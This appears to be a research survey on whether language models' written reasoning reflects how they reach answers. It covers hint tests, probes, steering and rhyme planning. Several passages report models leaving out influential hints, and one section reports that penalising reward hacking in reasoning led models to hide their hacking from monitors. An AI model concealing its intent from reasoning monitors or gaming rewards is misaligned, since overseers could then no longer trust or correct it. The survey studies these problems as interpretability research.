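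The scrambling result concerns how a model reads reasoning that has already been written. Sentence order could still matter while the model writes, because each sentence may depend on the one before. But the result weakens the common inference that if corrupting the reasoning changes the answer, the model must have followed the steps in order. The change shows only that the text affected the answer.

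### Planting a hint

A hint test adds a suggestion to the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When the model switches to the suggested answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

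Unlike the earlier tests, this one can show that an explanation leaves out a true cause of the answer, because the researchers supplied that cause themselves. Researchers disagree about how much the omission matters. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, since any short text must leave out most of what happens in the network. A hint could change which facts the model considers, and the written steps could then lead to the answer in the normal way.

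To test this, they separated two routes by which a hint can act. Let $p$ be the probability of the suggested answer. They measured

$$\text{direct effect} = p(\text{hint, old steps}) - p(\text{no hint, old steps})$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(\text{no hint, new steps}) - p(\text{no hint, old steps})$$

The old steps are those the model wrote without the hint, and the new steps are those it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose the suggested answer has a 10% chance with the old steps and no hint. If adding the hint but keeping the old steps raises the chance to 35%, the direct effect is 25 points. If using the new steps without the hint raises it from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

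With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when the prompt contained the suggested answer as metadata, but usually smaller when black squares marked the answer, as they had in the example questions.

So a hint can affect the answer through the written steps even when those steps don't mention it. But the model could still be rationalising. If it adopted the professor's answer at once and then argued for it, its written steps would also favour that answer, and they would have an indirect effect when the model read them without the hint. Telling these accounts apart requires examining the computation itself, for example by tracing a model's internal steps as it works backwards from a hint.

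Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for two Llama models. For the other two hint types, more samples made little difference. A single sample can therefore understate a model's ability to mention a hint, but even when one response mentions it, the others may still leave it out.

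The language model that the researchers used to judge whether a response mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions that human annotators had marked, so some explanations it counted as silent did mention the hint. When the researchers kept only responses that contained none of the hint's words, two of their other tests still showed that many of the silent explanations affected the answer.

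### Asking a question and its reverse

Hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from the influences in an ordinary prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses no hints. It uses 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", on topics such as the locations of places and the release dates of films. In each pair, one answer should be yes and the other no.

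Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no in 198 of 200 responses when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The responses often gave India's location in the northern hemisphere as the reason. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 responses. One of these gave as a reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

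The researchers took ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, if the model leaned towards yes or no on similar questions, and if that lean pointed to the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. The rates for some of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, were:

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
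| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

Models that reason at length before answering did best, but more reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate with a limit of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. With the larger limit, it invented reasons to say yes or no to some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

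The main rival explanation is that the model recalls facts unevenly. This could account for many of the flagged pairs, since in about half of them only the facts changed. It cannot explain the pairs in which the model used the same facts for both questions but argued differently from them, which made up a median of 18% of flagged pairs across eight models.

A flagged pair is good evidence that no single stable rule produced both answers, whatever the explanations claim. An unflagged pair is much weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate, because a model that always called the more famous river the longer one would never contradict itself, even if its explanations cited lengths that played no part in its answers. The paper therefore treats this kind of consistency as necessary, but not sufficient, for an explanation to match the internal computation.

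### Training on the reasoning text

What a model mentions also depends on how developers trained it to write. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge hints that influenced it. The rate at which it did so rose from 8% to 42%, and to as much as 94% after further training on tasks that rewarded the model for following hints. A low mention rate may therefore partly reflect the model's reporting habits.

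Training can also push the text the other way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; see also Dragan and Popa, 2026) examines a small training run, unconnected with any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reward process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause.

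This was a single small run, but its result matches earlier work. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model's stated intent to exploit loopholes did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. Google avoids training directly against its reasoning monitors for this reason, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

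In a hint test, two models could take the same shortcut equally often and still get very different scores. Comparing mention rates across companies, or across versions of one model, may show only differences in training on the text, not in how the models reach their answers.

### Why the text cannot reveal a search

Two models might both choose hotel B before they write anything, one by comparing the three totals and the other by the smallest-number shortcut. Cutting the reasoning, or replacing it with dots, leaves both answers at B. A mistake in the written sums might change either answer, but that depends on how the model reads its own text, not on how it first chose.

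Changing the prompt is more informative. Suppose hotel B's room now costs £45 and its taxi £50. Hotel B is still the cheapest, at £95 in total, but the smallest number is now the £30 taxi at hotel A. If the model answers "A", it was choosing the hotel with the smallest number; an answer of "B" rules out that shortcut. With enough variations, a researcher can rule out every shortcut they have thought of.

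However, a model could get every variation right without a search. A network might learn many small overlapping rules that pick the cheapest hotel from the six prices, without representing any hotel's total. Its answers would match those of a model that computes and compares three totals. The same problem applies to Hou and Tang's puzzles.

Psychologists can sometimes get around this problem by measuring reaction times, because people often take longer when they have more items to check. Timing doesn't help with a standard language model, because a forward pass runs through the same number of layers whether it compares three hotels or none. The two models differ in whether the network represents hotel A's total and whether the choice depends on that total, and neither difference has to show up in the text.

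## Is the answer settled before the written reasoning begins?

Two models that write the same text can have different activations, and those activations may contain information about the answer long before either model states it. A probe at the last token of the prompt can detect this information before the model writes any reasoning. Further tests are needed to show whether the model uses the information and whether the reasoning could still change the answer.

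### Building the probe

Cox and colleagues ended every prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and built their probe from the residual stream at the colon. If $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ are the average vectors for the two answers at a given layer, the probe direction $w$ and the score $s$ of a new question with vector $x$ are

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

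Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with averages of (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". Then $w$ is (2, −1). A new question with the vector (2, 0) scores 0.89 and one with (0, 2) scores −0.45, so the model is more likely to answer "yes" to the first.

The usual measure of such a probe is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. If three "yes" questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two "no" questions score 0.4 and −0.3, the "yes" question scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

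The models had to choose between options (A) and (B). Cox and colleagues randomised which letter meant "yes", so a probe that had only learned to predict the letter would have failed.

### Four yes-or-no tasks

The experiment used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. The others were to judge whether an action is socially appropriate, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement about the order of three objects follows from two clues. The accuracies below are averages over the five models.

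| Task | AUC, lowest to highest | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 78% | 80% |
| Social judgement | 0.993 to 0.998 | 86% | 86% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 69% | 78% |

For the first two tasks, the final answer was almost perfectly predictable before the model had written anything. Answers were hardest to predict for logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues suggest that models often compute those answers while they write.

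That explanation only partly fits the averages. Written reasoning helped about as much with sports as with logical deduction, but the probes predicted answers much better on sports. Within logical deduction, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while the 2-billion-parameter model gained nothing and had the lowest. A low AUC may sometimes just mean that a model answers erratically, so there is no stable answer to predict.

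A good probe also doesn't guarantee that the model can give the answer without its reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of correct answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model changed 52% of its correct answers about sports, although its probe for that task had an AUC of 0.956. Conversely, the two smaller Qwen models changed none of their 50 sampled answers on logical deduction, although their probes reached an AUC of only about 0.7.

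One reason for such mismatches is that a model can compute an answer when the text calls for one. After the ellipsis come the words "So the best answer is:", and the model can consult the question again as it processes them. It may produce the right answer there even if it had not represented that answer at the earlier colon.

### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe direction affects the answer by adding it to the activations, at strengths of up to 20 times its own length, on questions the models had originally answered correctly. In every model and task, the probe direction flipped more answers than random directions of the same length did. At high strengths, the random directions still flipped about half the answers, as one would expect if the models were choosing at random between two options. The gap between the probe and random directions was widest for the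 two largest models, mostly because random directions flipped fewer of their answers.

Some of these altered replies supported the new answer with a false premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. In the Messi example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other replies, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

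A language model judged a random sample of 200 flipped answers. It classified 47 as confabulations, 40 as drawing conclusions that did not follow from true premises, 108 as having both faults, and 5 as sound. Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, since a model has to choose a falsehood that supports the answer. That is reasonable for the 47 confabulations, but more than half of the sample was incoherent, and incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger.

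These results show that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the answer, but not that the state at the colon normally does so. The researchers added the vector at every token the model wrote, including those in the answer, so it could have pushed the model directly towards "yes". The limes reply looks a lot like that. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest stopping the steering before the final-answer phrase. A stricter test would change only the vector at the colon. Later positions can access that vector through attention, so a flipped answer would show that the earlier state partly commits the model to an answer.

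The results were also much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its probes did worse on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Steering flipped hardly any more answers than the random baseline, even on anachronisms, so the researchers could rarely change an answer even when the probes could predict it. Cox and colleagues speculate that a reasoning model's answer depends more on what it writes, but the steering method may also have been a poor fit for this model.

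### Answers that form during the writing

Arithmetic is useful for studying answers that take several steps, because each intermediate result is a number that researchers can probe for. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), nine open models attempted problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Worked examples in the prompt showed them how to write out the solution, first finding that B is 5 and then that A is 6. Eight models solved virtually all problems of this type, and the smallest solved 93%.

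The researchers trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, and no sum appeared in both sets. They treated a value as computed starting at the first position where a probe predicted it more than 90% of the time.

Before the written solution began, no model reached that threshold for either number:

| Value | Additions needed | Best probe accuracy before the solution, across nine models | Best probe accuracy during the solution |
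|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 29% to 67% | 95% to 100% |
| A | 2 | 18% to 26% | 93% to 100% |

Five of the nine models had the same score for A, 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. So the probes found little or no sign of the final answer before the writing started. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute every necessary result as they write, including the ones that take a single addition. This conclusion is a bit too strong for B. Under a 90% threshold, 67% accuracy counts as no answer, and the larger Qwen models seem to have done some of this addition while reading.

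That early work may not have been aimed at finding the answer. Some problems included an extra equation, such as "C=4+5", that the solution didn't need. Before the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began writing, the probes found the relevant B 48% of the time and the irrelevant C 44% of the time. The gap became large only during the written solution, when the rate rose to 100% for B and fell to 24% for C.

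Activation patching supported the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the activations for one equation at a time, across four layers, with those from a problem that had different numbers. Replacements in the written solution often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacements in the prompt had little effect. To write the 5 in "A=1+5", the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model relied on the "B=5" it had just written and did not appear to add 2 and 3 again.

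However, the researchers kept the written text the same during these tests, and the solution repeats the equations from the prompt. The model could still read the original numbers from its own copy after the prompt activations had changed. The patching shows that the model uses that copy when it has one, but not that it couldn't work from the prompt without one.

The same Qwen model solved 78% of the problems without writing out the steps when the worked examples gave only final answers. In that setting, the best probe accuracy before the model began its output was 41% for A and 69% for B, compared with 18% and 51% when the examples showed full solutions. The problems were the same, so the examples must have affected how much the model computed in advance. An experiment that asks a model to answer immediately can therefore cause computation that would otherwise have happened later or not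 at all.

### Following an answer through long reasoning

Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, and the answer may form during that writing or be settled early and stay the same. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked when the answer forms in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that often take several steps.

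They tried to predict the model's final answer at successive points in its reasoning, using three methods:

- An attention probe read the activations of all the tokens so far.
- Forced answering made the model choose a letter at once, as in the truncation test by Lanham and colleagues.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and inferred which answer the model favoured. It could also reply that the text gave no clear indication.

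Ordinary probes that read one token at a time failed here, with an average accuracy of 32% for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, where guessing would give about 25%. Information about the answer was apparently present at some tokens and absent from others. An attention probe deals with this by learning which tokens to consult. If $x_i$ is the vector at token $i$ and $q$ is a vector learned in training, the probe computes a weighted average

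$$\bar{x} = \sum_i a_i x_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot x_j}}$$

and predicts the answer from $\bar{x}$. Its average accuracy was 88%.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing as if it were still deliberating although its activations already indicate a confident answer. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of the work from the authors' company, Goodfire, notes that the term does not imply deception. Training rewards these models for correct answers and provides no particular incentive to state an answer as soon as they have one.

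To put a number on this, the researchers compared how fast the accuracy of each internal method rose with how fast the monitor's accuracy rose. Suppose the probe's accuracy climbs from 85% to 95% over the whole of the reasoning, while the monitor's climbs from 40% to 95%. The gains are 0.10 and 0.55, so the performativity rate is 0.45. The actual rates were:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
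|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the harder questions was still about half its rate on the easier ones. The researchers trained their probes on MMLU questions and used them unchanged on GPQA-Diamond, so the probes could have worked less well there and missed some early answers. But forced answering, which needs no probe, gave nearly the same rates.

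The measure compares only gains, so the rate would be zero even if the monitor stayed 30 points behind the probe throughout. It also depends on how readily the monitor gives an answer. The researchers told it to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early, which probably widened the gap on easy questions.

A simpler count is a closer measure of pre-commitment. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses by DeepSeek-R1, or 41%, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout the reasoning. For GPT-OSS it was 124 of 514, or 24%. Most answers from both models did not meet this strict standard, even on questions that mostly require recall.

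Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses illustrate the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% for the same answer. The other response was about the output of a line of Python code, and the probe also reached 90% for one option. The model then wrote that the question specified Python 3, where the syntax differs from Python 2. Both its text and the probe switched to another option, so the earlier 90% reading did not show that the answer was settled.

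### Model size and stopping early

A question that is easy for a large model can be hard for a small one. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test with smaller "distilled" versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are Qwen models trained on the large model's output. The best probe's average accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for the full model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

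This suggests that a small model uses its written reasoning to reach answers that a large one can recall. Forced answering was less useful for comparing model sizes because the small models often responded badly to being interrupted.

If an answer is already settled, the rest of the reasoning should make little difference to accuracy. The researchers tested this by stopping the model as soon as the probe was 95% confident and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. According to Goodfire, this cut DeepSeek-R1's token use by 68% on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97% of its accuracy, and by 33% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. Most of the omitted text therefore did not improve the answer, although the 3% loss on MMLU-Redux suggests that some of it was still correcting mistakes.

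### When the model changes course

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Actually" and then reconsider. This could be a habit of style or reflect a real change in the model's internal prediction. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses, such turning points occurred 0.020 times per step when the probe was confident throughout and 0.045 otherwise. The rates for GPT-OSS were 0.053 and 0.096.

Turning points are about twice as common when the answer is uncertain, which is some evidence that they are more than stylistic. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. A twofold difference doesn't support that wording, because models evidently also write "Wait" when the probe's prediction stays steady.

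Boppana and colleagues tested whether models reconsider soon after their internal prediction changes. They looked for jumps of 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence in its leading answer, then checked the next ten steps for signs of reconsidering, such as "Wait". On MMLU-Redux, both models were more likely to reconsider after a jump than at other times. This was not true on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the size of the window. A "Wait" therefore gives some information about the response as a whole, but it does not reliably mark when the internal prediction changes.

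### Hints that decide the answer

Researchers can also study early commitment by hinting at an answer before the model starts to reason. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models the same questions with and without a hint. They wanted to predict, before the reasoning began, whether the hint would make a model switch its answer. They left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

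The probes had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82 across models, question sets and types of hint. A narrower test used only responses that agreed with the hint, and the task was to tell whether the model had switched to that answer or would have given it anyway. A probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read all the reasoning, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better.

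So the early activations predict whether the model will follow the hint, though far from perfectly. The probes may be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision to follow the hint. A model is probably easier to sway when it is unsure of its own answer, so a probe that detected this uncertainty would predict many of the switches to the hinted answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use have any causal role.

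They also trained probes to identify which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen-3-8B on one set of questions, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The late rise does not show that the hint determined the answer, because the hinted option was also easy to identify at the end when the model had rejected it.

### Forecasts

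Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models trained for the difficult task of answering open-ended questions about the future from a set of news articles. When they forced a model to answer before it had written any reasoning, it usually gave, in a single pass, the same forecast and confidence that it later settled on. Written reasoning improved accuracy only slightly.

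For some questions, the early answers were spread over several possibilities, and the reasoning then narrowed the choice. Sarfati and colleagues used this spread to decide which questions needed reasoning, and generated 30% to 47% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Like the answer probabilities that Cui and Ye measured, this spread is not enough to show a hidden search.

The researchers also removed articles from the prompt. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not, so the article must have influenced the forecast in a way the reasoning did not reflect. Changes in the forecast correlated more strongly with changes in the probes' output (rank correlation 0.57) than with changes in the reasoning (0.22). When the researchers instead added misleading articles, the reasoning failed to reflect their influence only 2.9% of the time.

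### Why some answers settle earlier than others

Difficulty explains much of this variation but not all of it, since forecasts are hard to get right and still settle early, while answers to the easy sums that Kudo and colleagues used form late. How much the model gains from writing down intermediate steps seems to matter more. Reasoning adds little to a forecast or a question of recall, because no sequence of short calculations leads to the answer. An arithmetic problem has such a sequence, and each written result makes the next step simpler.

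The Qwen model seems to have left the sums for later because the worked examples showed that there would be room to do them. Limited depth cannot explain the delay, because two additions need far fewer serial steps than a pass through dozens of layers allows, and the model solved most of these problems without writing anything in between. The delay makes sense given how such models learn, since computing steps in advance does little to improve the prediction of the next word if those steps will appear in the text anyway.

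Whether an answer settles early therefore depends on the model, the question and the format. DeepSeek-R1 can have settled its answer to "New World Order" before it starts writing when its 1.5-billion-parameter version has not, and a small change to the prompt can shift some of the computation forward. A finding about one combination is weak evidence about another. All the models in these experiments are open, and none is as capable as the leading models of late 2026. If the trend with size continues, those leading models will settle more questions before they write, but people will also give them harder questions.

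### Why a settled answer is not yet an explanation

Most of these probes predict a verdict, such as "yes", a letter or a forecast. To have worked out an explanation in advance, a model must also represent the reasons before it starts writing. The closest thing to a reason in these experiments is the value of B in the arithmetic problems, which is a step towards A and was only partly present before the writing began.

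The directions that Cox and colleagues found look more like verdicts than reasons. When they translated the directions into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary, they got general terms such as "impossible" for anachronisms and "unlikely" for sports. As with the Messi question, a model might arrive at "impossible" by comparing the dates of the iPhone and the Battle of Iwo Jima or from word associations alone, and the probe would do equally well in both cases.

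When the researchers steered the model towards "yes" in the Messi example, it gave a new fact about Messi's career to support that answer. An answer can therefore lead a model to write a fluent, relevant reason that played no part in reaching it, though this doesn't mean that models normally invent their reasons.

To test whether a model works out its explanation before writing it, a researcher would need questions where different reasons support the same answer. Suppose the soldier at Iwo Jima has both an iPhone and a smartwatch. The answer is the same whichever device the model mentions, so a probe that reads only the answer cannot predict which device the explanation will be about. If a probe at the colon could predict this, and changing the activations it reads made the model write about the other device, those activations would contain part of the explanation as well as the answer.

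## Do models choose a later word before writing the words that lead to it?

If a model has worked out an explanation in advance, its activations must contain information about words it has not yet written. The simplest case to test is a single word. A model might choose a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, then pick the earlier words to suit it. This is a small-scale version of rationalising, in which a model settles on a conclusion and then builds an argument for it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *What's the Plan?*.

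A model plans forward when it forms a representation at an earlier position that causes a particular later word. It also plans backward if it uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the later word. If it selects the later word early but would have written the same preceding words anyway, it plans only forward.

### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write the line's first six words without regard to the ending and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

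"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced the computation with a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder with 30 million features that can contribute to every later layer. The paper worked back from "rabbit" and found important features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features at the word "it" activated features for the rhyme sound, which activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

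The researchers tested this path by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also injected a "green" feature taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same edit at any other token did not change the last word.

The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the end of the line. They promoted a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison, and the model wrote instead that his hunger "was a powerful habit".

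In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word, either "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. One of the examples printed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

An injection shows that the model can write towards a word researchers have put there, but it is weaker evidence that the model usually chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some features or because the model did not always plan. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is. Finding two active candidates doesn't show that the model searched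 either, because there is no evidence here that it gave each one a value and compared them.

### What should count as planning?

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the same behaviour in open models. They first had to decide what would count as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe that predicts a later word is not enough. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task requires no planning.

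"Latent Planning Emerges with Scale" defines planning as having a representation that meets two conditions. It must cause the model to write a specific word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write a context in which that word or concept fits (backward planning). The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" can meet the first condition without the second. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" didn't affect the word before it.

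The conditions exclude some results that other researchers have described as planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict features of a model's response from its activations at the prompt, and treated success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one version of this, giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced an animal. A probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals Llama-3 8B would write about.

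Then they replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change. The words before the animal also gave little indication of which one would follow. One sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", but "small, curious" would fit many other animals.

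The patch left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the choice of animal could still have depended on earlier tokens. But the information the probe read at the last token mostly didn't determine that choice. The results of Dong and colleagues are therefore good evidence that information about later words can be decoded, but not that the model uses it to plan. *ParaScopes* (2025) provides the same kind of evidence. It reports that the broad subject of the next paragraph can be decoded from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at a paragraph break, about as well as from the next paragraph's first 5 to 10 tokens.

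Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a different pair of criteria, which they can check partly automatically:

- **Future-token encoding:** a feature at an earlier position points to the later word. If one translates the feature's direction into vocabulary items, the later word is near the top of the list.
- **Precursor influence:** suppressing that feature changes the next word the model writes, changes at least one word between there and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

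The researchers call it improvisation when a feature points to the later word but affects the output only at the position just before that word. They make no judgement when suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense. They also make none when the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model may just be attending to it.

In the couplet, suppressing "rabbit" meets the second criterion, precursor influence, at the point where the model is about to write "like", because "like" changes and "rabbit" disappears. The criterion only requires the words in between to change, so an edit that made the model write something unrelated could meet it without affecting a plan. Hanna and Ameisen also require that the words in between suit the planned word, which is harder to show.

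### "An" before "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, which the model has not written yet. Hanna and Ameisen used this to study planning one word ahead. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by one completed example to show the format. The correct continuation is "an accountant". Their set had 353 nouns that take "a" and 105 that take "an".

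All the models did well on "a", the more common article. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did consistently well on "an", and the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, never wrote it. The smaller models often knew the noun, since they could usually supply it once they had the right article. A second task, about animals that leave a group, showed more clearly that small models could compute a later word without using it to choose an earlier one. They worked out that one dog was left and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

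The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that were active at the word "is", before the article, and that activated features promoting "an". To test whether the model needed them, the researchers set the features to zero on prompts it had answered correctly. The probability of the correct article fell when it was "an" but hardly changed when it was "a". On prompts that models had got wrong, the researchers multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely where it was correct. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

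The difference between the articles makes sense if models write "a" by default. A model can then write "a" before "therapist" without any information about the noun, but something must override the default for it to write "an" before "accountant".

The same results could also arise if the direction for "accountant" happened to resemble the output direction for "an". Representing accountants would then slightly raise the score of "an" directly, without any step linking the noun to its article. To check this, the researchers changed the "accountant" features again but froze all the other features, so that only the direct effect on the output remained. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

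One might also object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single word, so it has nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models showed the same pattern with "is 1" in the animal task, and they are unlikely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit.

This is the most complete evidence of planning in an open model, because it identifies the later word, finds its representation and shows how that representation changes an earlier word. But the plan covers only one word, and the result doesn't carry over reliably to other grammar. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle". In ten Chinese sentences, swapping the noun features changed the measure word as expected in about 20% to 52% of cases, generally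 more often in larger models.

### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar and colleagues wanted a method that needs no transcoder, since training one takes a lot of compute. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words in "-ight", they collected first lines that ended in that sound and averaged the activations at a single token. Like Cox and colleagues, they then subtracted one average from the other, here the old rhyme's from the new rhyme's, and multiplied the result by 1.5. They added this vector only at that token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. Gemma 2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the "-ight" vector, it wrote "Soaring above bathed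 in a golden light".

In all but two of the models, steering at the last word produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the original rhyme without steering. The two exceptions were base models that rhymed poorly anyway.

To test for backward planning, the researchers checked whether a line still leads to its rhyme after the first line of the couplet is removed. One model had rhymed "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete the second line again. If the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every" without regard to the rhyme, it should now produce an "-ick" word no more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than this baseline. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that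 rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

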